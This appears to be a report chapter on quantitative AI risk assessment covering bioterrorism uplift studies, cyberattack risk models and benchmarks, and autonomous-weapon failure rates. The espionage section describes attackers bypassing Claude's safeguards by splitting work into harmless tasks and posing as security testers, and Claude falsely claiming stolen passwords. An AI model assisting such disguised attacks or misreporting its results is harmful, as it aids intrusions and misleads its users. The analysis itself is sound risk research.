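The risk had not necessarily become 1.5%, because the experts who gave that figure were imagining a world where AI had reached a level they expected only in the 2030s, and they may have assumed that such an AI would also be very useful in a laboratory. A later survey by the same institute suggests that people did not simply switch to the higher figure once AI passed the test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a very similar question at least four months after o3 reached that level. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the respondents were a different group and the event in the later survey included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

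The median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Both surveys estimated the risk of human-caused epidemics, which is a broader category than terrorism. Parry and colleagues specify that the term includes accidental releases, which could become more or less likely for reasons unrelated to AI misuse.

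Safeguards lower the forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase, but the experts assumed strong measures. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a combination in which developers keep the most advanced models' weights closed and protect them against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), while major economies require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The US policy of November 2026 covers only part of this screening, and capable open-weight models are already available. The 0.4% forecast therefore applies to a world with stronger defences than today's.

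### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI's knowledge helps beginners do practical work. The study came from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The study's funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Both advised on the design but had no authority over it.

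The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use ordinary internet resources, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks with harmless materials, and nobody taught them how to do the work. Three core tasks represented the main stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and making a virus that researchers use to deliver genes.

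Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks, and the low success rates also made an improvement hard to detect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

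Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also reduce success by about a quarter. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at least a little is 85.5%. Because the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been if more people had succeeded.

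The trial may overstate what a beginner could do alone, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. It may also understate what AI can do for someone who knows how to use it, because participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. However, participants who used the models more did no better in cell culture, so more time with the same models might not have helped.

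### How AI can pass the test and still help beginners little

The virology test measures whether a model can answer well-posed questions written by experts. Beginners may not know enough to ask such questions. In the laboratory, a participant has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then follow a good one by hand. In the trial, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

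In an experiment without laboratory work, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners questions from eight biology benchmarks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they did worse than the AI models did on their own. Beginners therefore failed to make full use of the models' ability even when the task involved no laboratory work.

An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose an unaided person finds the correct advice half the time, and AI supplies it every time. If a beginner can carry out correct advice only 10% of the time, AI raises the beginner's chance of success from 5% to 10%. If a trained worker can carry it out 80% of the time, the same AI raises that worker's chance from 40% to 80%. The AI would get a perfect score on a test of its advice, but a trial with 76 beginners in each group would probably miss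 the beginners' gain of five percentage points.

The test result therefore makes it hard to argue that AI lacks the relevant knowledge, but the trial suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle for beginners in 2025. Neither result establishes how much AI helps trained people. An assessor would need to use the two results for different steps of a scenario and for different attackers.

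### How forecasters reacted

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Almost everyone overestimated how well the participants would do.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median respondent | 12% | 27% |
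| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, possibly because they found it hard to imagine a complete beginner struggling with work they knew well. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences noisy. Still, experts had underestimated AI when they predicted that it would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030, and they then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Making all expert forecasts in this domain more alarming, or all of them less alarming, would therefore not correct both errors.

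Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. There are good reasons why such a surprising result did not change the estimates more. The trial has little bearing on accidents or on attacks by experts, both of which the estimate includes. The estimate was also for 2028, whereas the trial tested models from mid-2025.

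The forecasters' median estimate would be 0.7% if a repeat with 2026 models found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. But they did not expect results this strong. Their median forecast for success with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the first of those forecasts remains untested. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists meeting described a similar delay, saying that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and had tested models created in 2022.

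### From success in the laboratory to the risk of an epidemic

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, more explicitly converts trial results into an estimate of risk. Suppose AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also produces significant results in a study of operational risk, which extends beyond the laboratory stage. Righetti concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. He bases his model on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

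The 0.1% is lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% partly because it covers only lone attackers. The risk rises more steeply in Righetti's model, where a 10-point gain adds 0.5 percentage points, than in Parry and colleagues' hypothetical trial, where a 20-point gain added 0.4. But the conditions differ, because synthesising a pathogen like influenza is harder for a student than completing the trial's separate tasks, and Righetti also assumes a worrying result about the rest of the attack.

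He puts the effect at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. Given the half-point increase in probability, this implies an average of about two million deaths per epidemic. If the average epidemic instead killed 100,000 people, the threshold in the July 2025 study, the same increase would mean 500 expected deaths a year. The estimate therefore depends as much on the assumed severity, which laboratory trials cannot test, as on the trial data.

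The models of mid-2025 had probably not already produced a ten-point gain, at least for beginners with eight weeks to work. A standard 95% interval calculated from the trial's success counts runs from about ten points worse with AI to about seven points better. The trial tests Righetti's condition only indirectly, because the tasks were different and about half of the participants came from outside biology-related subjects. It also cannot rule out a ten-point gain with later models.

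Experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's report gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is more sceptical of setting any number. It gives an illustrative limit for cyberattacks but none for biology, where its researchers judged the evidence too thin. Righetti's figure is still useful for working out which assumptions matter and how a new trial should change an estimate, but it is a poor basis for a rule that allows a model at 0.5% and bans one at 0.6%.

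### Skilled attackers and new kinds of threat

In 2024 CNAS named four capabilities that experts should monitor because they would affect catastrophic biological risk the most:

- how well general AI models give instructions for advanced experiments
- how far cloud labs and automation reduce the need for practical skill
- what research reveals about why some people are genetically more susceptible to infectious diseases
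- how precisely scientists can engineer viruses

The trial of beginners directly addresses only the first. Progress on the second could make the trial's result obsolete, because beginners who can leave the practical work to a machine or a paid service no longer need the laboratory skill to do it themselves. Hong and colleagues caution against applying their estimate to AI systems connected to automated laboratories. The last two mainly concern what sophisticated groups could do. CNAS regarded weapons that target particular genetic groups as speculative, and noted that scientists would first have to solve several technical problems, which may not be solvable.

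Experts have been tested on written plans, but apparently no laboratory trials with experts have been published. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's account of how it tested a model) describes an exercise with 33 participants in which biologists with PhDs planned difficult virology work. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Assessors judged that no plan was fully viable. An experienced team could correct a flawed plan more easily than the beginners in the Active Site trial could, so this result deserves more weight in a scenario involving skilled attackers.

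Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, one for known weapons and one for novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Both can be true because a model can save a capable team time on a known problem without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. Readers therefore learn little about biological risk from a statement that a model is "below the threshold" unless the developer specifies the threshold, the attacker and whether the safeguards were on.

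## Critical infrastructure: cyberattack models and tests

Criminals and states attack computer networks every day, so analysts of critical infrastructure can check many of their estimates against real losses, which biosecurity analysts cannot do. Much less data exists on attacks that could cause a catastrophe, such as a long blackout across several regions, so analysts still depend on scenarios, expert judgement and tests on simulated networks to assess them.

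### A long record of smaller attacks

In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Many victims never report, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses this figure only as a lower bound. For the worldwide total, it relies on an estimate of about $500 billion a year. Despite the many recorded cases, that estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes spending on defence and leaves out stolen intellectual property, which is hard to value.

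The UK's National Cyber Security Centre counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, compared with 89 the year before. Only 18 of these were in the more serious "highly significant" category. Sabotage of physical equipment is rarer still. In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. This was the first blackout that investigators traced to a cyberattack, and there have been few cases since.

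Recent figures also go out of date quickly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's six-step method to cyberattacks and collected data on ransomware payments for their baseline. In one large survey, the average payment had fallen from $2 million to $1 million in a year. Averages reported by other companies for 2024 and early 2025 ranged from about $550,000 to $2.7 million.

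The domain also changes in slower ways, as researchers find new software flaws and attackers exploit them sooner. Mandiant, Google's security company, calculated that the average time between the release of a patch (a software repair) and the first attack on the flaw fell from 32 days in 2021–22 to five days in 2023. Utilities cannot replace their equipment nearly that fast. The US standards agency NIST estimates that industrial control components last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers.

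The threat can rise without any visible attack. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water operators, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. Counting blackouts would not have revealed these intrusions. The possible damage also grows as services become more dependent on one another, because a power cut can disrupt hospitals, phone networks and factories.

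### Nine scenarios, two of them blackouts

Murray and colleagues modelled nine attacks. In the simplest, an amateur tricks a small business into paying an invoice to the wrong account, and in the most sophisticated, a leading state steals weapons designs. The others include data theft and ransomware at small and large firms, and two attacks in which a skilled state team cuts off electricity.

The first blackout affects a regional US utility with about 500,000 customers, tens of thousands of whom lose power for hours or days. The second affects a utility with seven to nine million customers, about a million of whom lose power, and causes billions of dollars in direct losses. In both scenarios the attackers limit the damage to avoid provoking full retaliation. Neither blackout would come near the 2026 expert survey's threshold of $100 billion or a million deaths. The larger one might kill dozens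 of people, though, which is enough to meet the lowest threshold in use. The study measures all harm in dollars and does not count deaths separately.

For ransomware at small firms, the baseline has ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and a success does about $0.8 million in damage:

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

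Murray and colleagues could check this figure against actual ransom payments, but nobody can make a similar check for the blackouts. The ten groups would collect about $20 million in ransoms, and if all such criminals earned at the same rate, the world total would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, while *BountyBench* (2025) uses real flaws that companies had rewarded people for finding. The researchers considered two levels of AI. The first represents the best systems of late 2025, which had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks they attempted and found 12.5% of the flaws in *BountyBench*. The second is a hypothetical system that can do every task in both benchmarks. At both levels, attackers can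 use the AI without safeguards.

Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they estimated only the scenario of ransomware at small firms. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model in place of the experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers. The estimates of how AI affects blackouts therefore have much weaker support than those for small-firm ransomware.

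### Higher success, more attacks and bigger targets

Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can help attackers. *Efficacy uplift* is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the chance without it. *Volume uplift* is the same ratio for the number of attacks in a year, which can grow because there are more attackers or because each one attacks more often. *Target uplift* means attackers can take on larger and better defended victims. It has no formula, so the researchers looked for it by comparing small targets with large ones.

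With late-2025 AI, attacks became more likely to succeed in seven of the nine scenarios. The number of attacks rose most for invoice fraud and data theft. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of a change in risk, because the simulated experts thought that extra attempts would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them.

Evidence for target uplift was mixed. Ransomware groups showed little sign of moving to larger firms. The number of state teams attacking large power companies grew faster than the number attacking small ones, especially once AI could do every benchmark task, but successful attacks still increased more against the small companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI of late 2025 could not help much with the sophisticated exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) needed for the larger blackout, but that the hypothetical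 system could. The risk could therefore rise sharply once AI can help with these exploits.

The simulated experts' estimates for ransomware at small firms have wide uncertainty ranges. Each entry gives the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that can do every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
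| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Damage per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The damage estimate for late-2025 AI spans a factor of about 200, and the stronger AI roughly doubles the most likely value. The $103 million figure with AI is not directly comparable to the $102 million baseline, so their closeness does not show that AI added nothing. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The human experts expected considerably larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

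When Murray and colleagues compared averages, late-2025 AI raised total risk in seven scenarios and lowered it in two (theft of weapons designs and ransomware at large firms). The simulated experts attributed the decreases to AI tools sometimes misleading or hindering skilled attackers. The researchers also noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. These ranges left out the most costly outcomes and lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall in risk may come from using a language model to simulate experts.

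*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, focuses on programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Its researchers think the main bottleneck is developing "elite exploits", which work on widely used software without any action by the user. In a pilot survey, they asked cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters to suppose that AI had made the ability to develop such exploits widely available. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The survey was small, and it did not test whether AI has made this ability widely available.

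SaferAI's models also keep defences fixed as AI improves. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic argued that experts asked to estimate yearly damage directly could account for how criminals, companies and governments would react. SaferAI's researchers would like to collect such broad estimates too and use them to calibrate their detailed ones. They had not yet tested their models against incident data, which is a serious omission because such data exist in this domain. All nine scenarios begin with a human attacker, so they exclude events like the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by AI agents.

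### Benchmarks that newer models have passed

All the results for late-2025 AI are now too old to describe the present risk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved every Cybench task in its test set, so newer AI already matches the hypothetical system on Cybench. In the small-firm scenario, Cybench scores determine factors such as how well attackers encrypt files and how much recovery costs. BountyBench scores determine how easily attackers break in and how many groups take part, and the estimated damage was far more sensitive to these scores. The results for the hypothetical system describe today's risk only if newer models can also complete every BountyBench task.

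Even an up-to-date score would be hard to convert into risk. The best system with published results had found five flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's ranking by difficulty. Murray and colleagues added these positions to get 113. Since the first 14 positions add up to 105, they treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. It had done only two of those, along with three much harder ones. Several newer models had also come out since those results, so the study probably understated what AI could do in late 2025.

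### The UK institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, directly tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported time horizons similar to METR's, but for cybersecurity tasks and at an 80% success rate. For instance, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

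In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Leaving out any single model would still have given a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a new, faster trend.

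AISI's tasks had also become too easy to measure the newest models well. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It did so within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, which keeps results comparable over time. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would get better results than the published trend suggests.

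AISI also runs longer attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

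Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better at The Last Ones. The 95% interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the later one. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done, and this is some evidence that it was more capable. AISI warns that abilities can change noticeably between versions of one model, so an assessor needs to record which version the testers used.

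The ranges are easier to attack than a defended facility. Their networks are small, and the attacker already has a way in. AISI adds that the ranges have no active defenders or security tools, and that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. At a well-run power company, staff might notice the intruder and cut off its access, or keep the equipment running by hand. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that defenders would notice and stop the attack, a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%, since $0.6 \times 0.95^{32} \approx 0.12$. But an attacker who tried ten such companies independently would still have about a 70% chance of succeeding at at least one.

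The tests are more relevant to facilities with weak defences. Murray and colleagues describe regional utilities as "compliant on paper but vulnerable in reality". AISI planned to add active defences to its ranges, which would help show whether a model threatens well-protected networks or only neglected ones.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. In the 2025 tests for *BountyBench*, OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Other agents were about equally good at repairing and exploiting flaws. Finding a flaw without being told about it was much harder, and the best score was 12.5%. AI has since improved at this, and AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

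There is a good case that defence will gain overall. A software company can search all of its own code for flaws before selling the product, while attackers often see only the finished version. One repair protects every customer who installs it. AI developers can give defenders a new model before anyone else gets it. Attackers may also run out of easy targets as companies repair the simplest flaws.

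The argument that infrastructure is repaired too slowly concerns how long patches take to install. A power company may have to test a patch and wait for a planned shutdown before installing it. This caution is reasonable because the global IT outage of July 2024 began with a faulty update from a security company. But a published patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. SaferAI's critic therefore raised the possibility that large-scale searches for flaws could do more harm than good if operators cannot update in time. SaferAI expects small infrastructure operators to adopt AI more slowly than attackers do.

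An invented example shows how much installation speed matters. Suppose a supplier releases a patch to 1,000 offices and 1,000 industrial plants. Half of the sites still without the patch install it every 30 days for offices and every 360 days for plants.

| Time before attackers can use the flaw | Offices still unpatched | Plants still unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 125 | 841 |
| 30 days | 500 | 944 |
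| 5 days | 891 | 990 |

If AI cuts the attackers' delay from 30 days to five, many more offices are at risk, but the number of exposed plants hardly changes because nearly all were exposed even at 30 days. For the same reason, giving defenders a 90-day head start protects most of the offices but few of the plants. The plants' exposure depends more on how many flaws become public and how many attackers can use them. If AI doubles the number of serious flaws in control equipment that become public, the plants' exposure roughly doubles, even if defenders get the model first.

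Restricting access to a model can only delay the problem. AISI warns that capabilities now under tight control may spread over time, for example through open-weight models. If an open-weight model matched the restricted one after six months, about 71% of the plants would still be unpatched. Operators have other protections, such as disconnecting equipment from the internet, separating control systems from office networks and keeping manual controls. These also help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

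Each case could therefore be right about a different part of the domain. Defenders may gain an advantage in software that updates itself, such as web browsers, while old control equipment becomes more exposed. An assessor who averaged the two would understate the risk of a blackout.

### The 2025 espionage campaign and OpenAI's thresholds

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. It got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security company testing defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.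 Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

Incident reports like this one record what real attackers did, which no benchmark can. If labour had been the only limit, a group whose people did 10–20% of the work could have run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff. SaferAI's espionage scenario instead estimated that top state teams would make fewer attacks with late-2025 AI than without it. The campaign is a good reason to doubt that estimate, though it does not refute it, because the scenario involves a different kind of attack. Claude's mistakes, however, support the simulated experts' view that AI tools could hinder attackers.

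The report cannot establish how much AI increased the damage, because a state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI. Anthropic could also only observe attackers who used its own models, not those who ran open-weight models on their own computers.

Thresholds can give a warning before harm occurs. OpenAI classifies a model's cyber capability as "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a new model as High in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model.

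OpenAI applied the High classification to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without claiming proof that the model had reached that level, so the classification does not show that AI took seven months to get from one level to the other. OpenAI's classifications are also not comparable with other developers'. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause, so a model could count as High at OpenAI without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its formal thresholds in February 2026, though it still tests for them.

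OpenAI's classifications also describe what a model can do, not how many attackers can use it. The company allows only a small group to use Astra's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. The worm survey's forecasts apply only if the dangerous ability is widely available, and Astra's classification doesn't show that it is.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies a model's expected harm by an exposure factor to account for access. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through its developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. If a Critical model would add three times as much harm as a High one when both are public, restricting access to give it a factor of 0.1 would reduce its added harm to 0.3 times that of the public High model. If an equally capable open-weight model with a factor of 1.5 then appeared,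 it would add 4.5 times as much harm as the public High model, even though no developer's classification had changed.

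## Autonomous weapons: assessing risk without a record of catastrophes

No autonomous weapon is known to have caused a catastrophe. Analysts also lack the steady reports of smaller incidents that help them study cyberattacks, because armies rarely publish how their weapons fail or how often a machine chose the target. They have to build a risk estimate from separate parts, some of which are little better than guesses.

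### Weapons that choose targets and software that advises

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Defense Department's 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own after someone switches it on. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that this person may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Such a weapon need not be a drone or use AI. Dozens of navies have ships with guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, a technology much older than today's AI. Many drones don't meet the definition, because a human pilot chooses the target.

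AI that advises commanders might pick out possible targets in satellite images or rank them, but an officer decides whether to strike, so the AI's errors cause harm only if a person acts on them. That protection is weak if the officer has a few seconds per target and approves nearly everything. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a single weapon system. Under that definition, some advisory software would count as part of an autonomous weapon.

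Autonomy can also be a setting that users switch on or off. Maas and colleagues mention that South Korea briefly placed sentry guns with an optional autonomous mode on its border with the North. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed definition a critical gap. The most useful figure for a risk estimate is the number of attacks in which a machine chose the target. A count of weapons that could work this way is much easier to obtain but may be far too high.

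### Counting engagements instead of attackers

The misuse equation, which starts from the number of attackers, fits autonomous weapons poorly because they could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. A state could start one with weapons it bought for its own defence. The 2012 directive lists human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three crew members.

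Those accidents were tragedies for the crews, but they did not widen the war. One failure usually harms few people, and it leads to a catastrophe mainly if many weapons fail together or if another state responds with force. A better estimate of expected harm per year is therefore

$$H = N \times p_f \times p_e \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of engagements per year in which a machine selects the target, and $p_f$ is the chance that an engagement goes wrong, for instance because the weapon attacks a neutral country's aircraft. The chance that such a failure escalates into a catastrophe is $p_e$, and $c$ is the number of deaths if it does.

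In an invented example, an army's autonomous weapons take part in 10,000 engagements a year and fail in one of every 100,000. Engineers then make the weapons ten times more reliable, and commanders trust the new version enough to use it a hundred times as often. One failure in 10,000 escalates into a catastrophe.

| | Early weapons | Better weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements a year | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
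| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected failures a year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 9.5% | 63% |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Better AI has made each engagement ten times less likely to end in failure, but there are now a hundred times as many engagements, so the number of failures per year has risen tenfold. An assessor who tested only the weapon would report the improvement in reliability and miss the rise in failures, because the test doesn't measure how often the weapon is used.

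Opponents make the failure rate hard to estimate. They can jam signals, set out decoys and look for other ways to make the software fail. Suppose they find a trick that works in 1% of the million engagements and raises the failure rate there to 1 in 1,000. Those 10,000 engagements would produce ten expected failures a year, while all the others together would produce about one. The rate measured in peacetime tests would then be of very little use for estimating the total.

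Even without an opponent, such low failure rates are hard to prove. By the rule of three, an army would need three million test engagements without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. After a major software update, it could not assume that the old tests still applied.

The equation can also mislead when failures happen together, as they may when thousands of weapons run the same software and share its flaws. One isolated failure a year and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of 1,000 failures in a single day both give an expected one failure a year. But another government might accept an apology for one stray attack, whereas a thousand in a day would look like the start of a war. If the mass failure had a 50% chance of escalating, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 2,000, five times the figure for isolated failures. An assessor should therefore model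 mass failures as a separate scenario.

### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

One serious argument for autonomous weapons is that they would reduce harm, because machines do not get tired, panic or take revenge. A soldier who fears an ambush may shoot at an approaching car, while a robot can wait until it is more certain, because no one dies if the robot is destroyed. The United States has argued at the UN since 2018 that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise and spare civilians.

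People make terrible mistakes with weapons they control. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An autonomous weapon using the computer's data might not have fired.

The opposite happened in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A machine that relied on its own data could have passed the warning up as genuine. Two cases are too few to show which kind of error is more common, but they suggest that people and machines fail in different situations.

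The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on accuracy. The CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, 2025) estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Much of the gain comes from keeping drones on course after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Fewer stray drones should mean less accidental damage. But in these attacks a person has usually picked the target already, so the figures don't show whether software would choose targets well.

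If human-controlled weapons hit the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements and autonomous ones once in 10,000, switching would prevent nine out of ten mistakes, as long as the army fought the same number of engagements. The benefit could be larger if precise drones replaced artillery barrages. A risk assessment should count the lives saved. Yet an army could harm fewer civilians every year and still run a higher risk of catastrophe, because that risk depends heavily on a few errors during a crisis and on many weapons failing at once.

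### Could drone swarms kill a million people?

States or terrorists could also use autonomous weapons to kill large numbers of people deliberately. In their 2023 chapter, Maas and colleagues asked whether swarms of armed drones could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. They judged this unlikely in the near term, mainly because of cost and production capacity.

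Maas and colleagues started from a cost estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI risk. If a small armed drone cost $100, half of the drones each killed one person, and delivery doubled the price, an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Killing a million would cost $400 million. Maas and colleagues compared this with nuclear weapons, such as a US gravity bomb at about $4.9 million, and concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically.

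Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that buyers worldwide would purchase about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But consumers were buying around five million civilian drones a year, so they accepted that an attack on a catastrophic scale could become feasible if the whole civilian industry switched to weapons. They also warned that states expecting a war with an equally powerful opponent might increase production quickly.

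This has since happened in Ukraine, whose president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in October 2024 that the country could make four million drones a year. That figure is not strictly comparable with the one from Janes, which was probably counting larger, reusable aircraft, and it includes drones that carry no weapons. Even so, one country at war now claims a capacity close to the output of the entire consumer market in 2020, so limited production capacity is no longer a good reason to dismiss the scenario.

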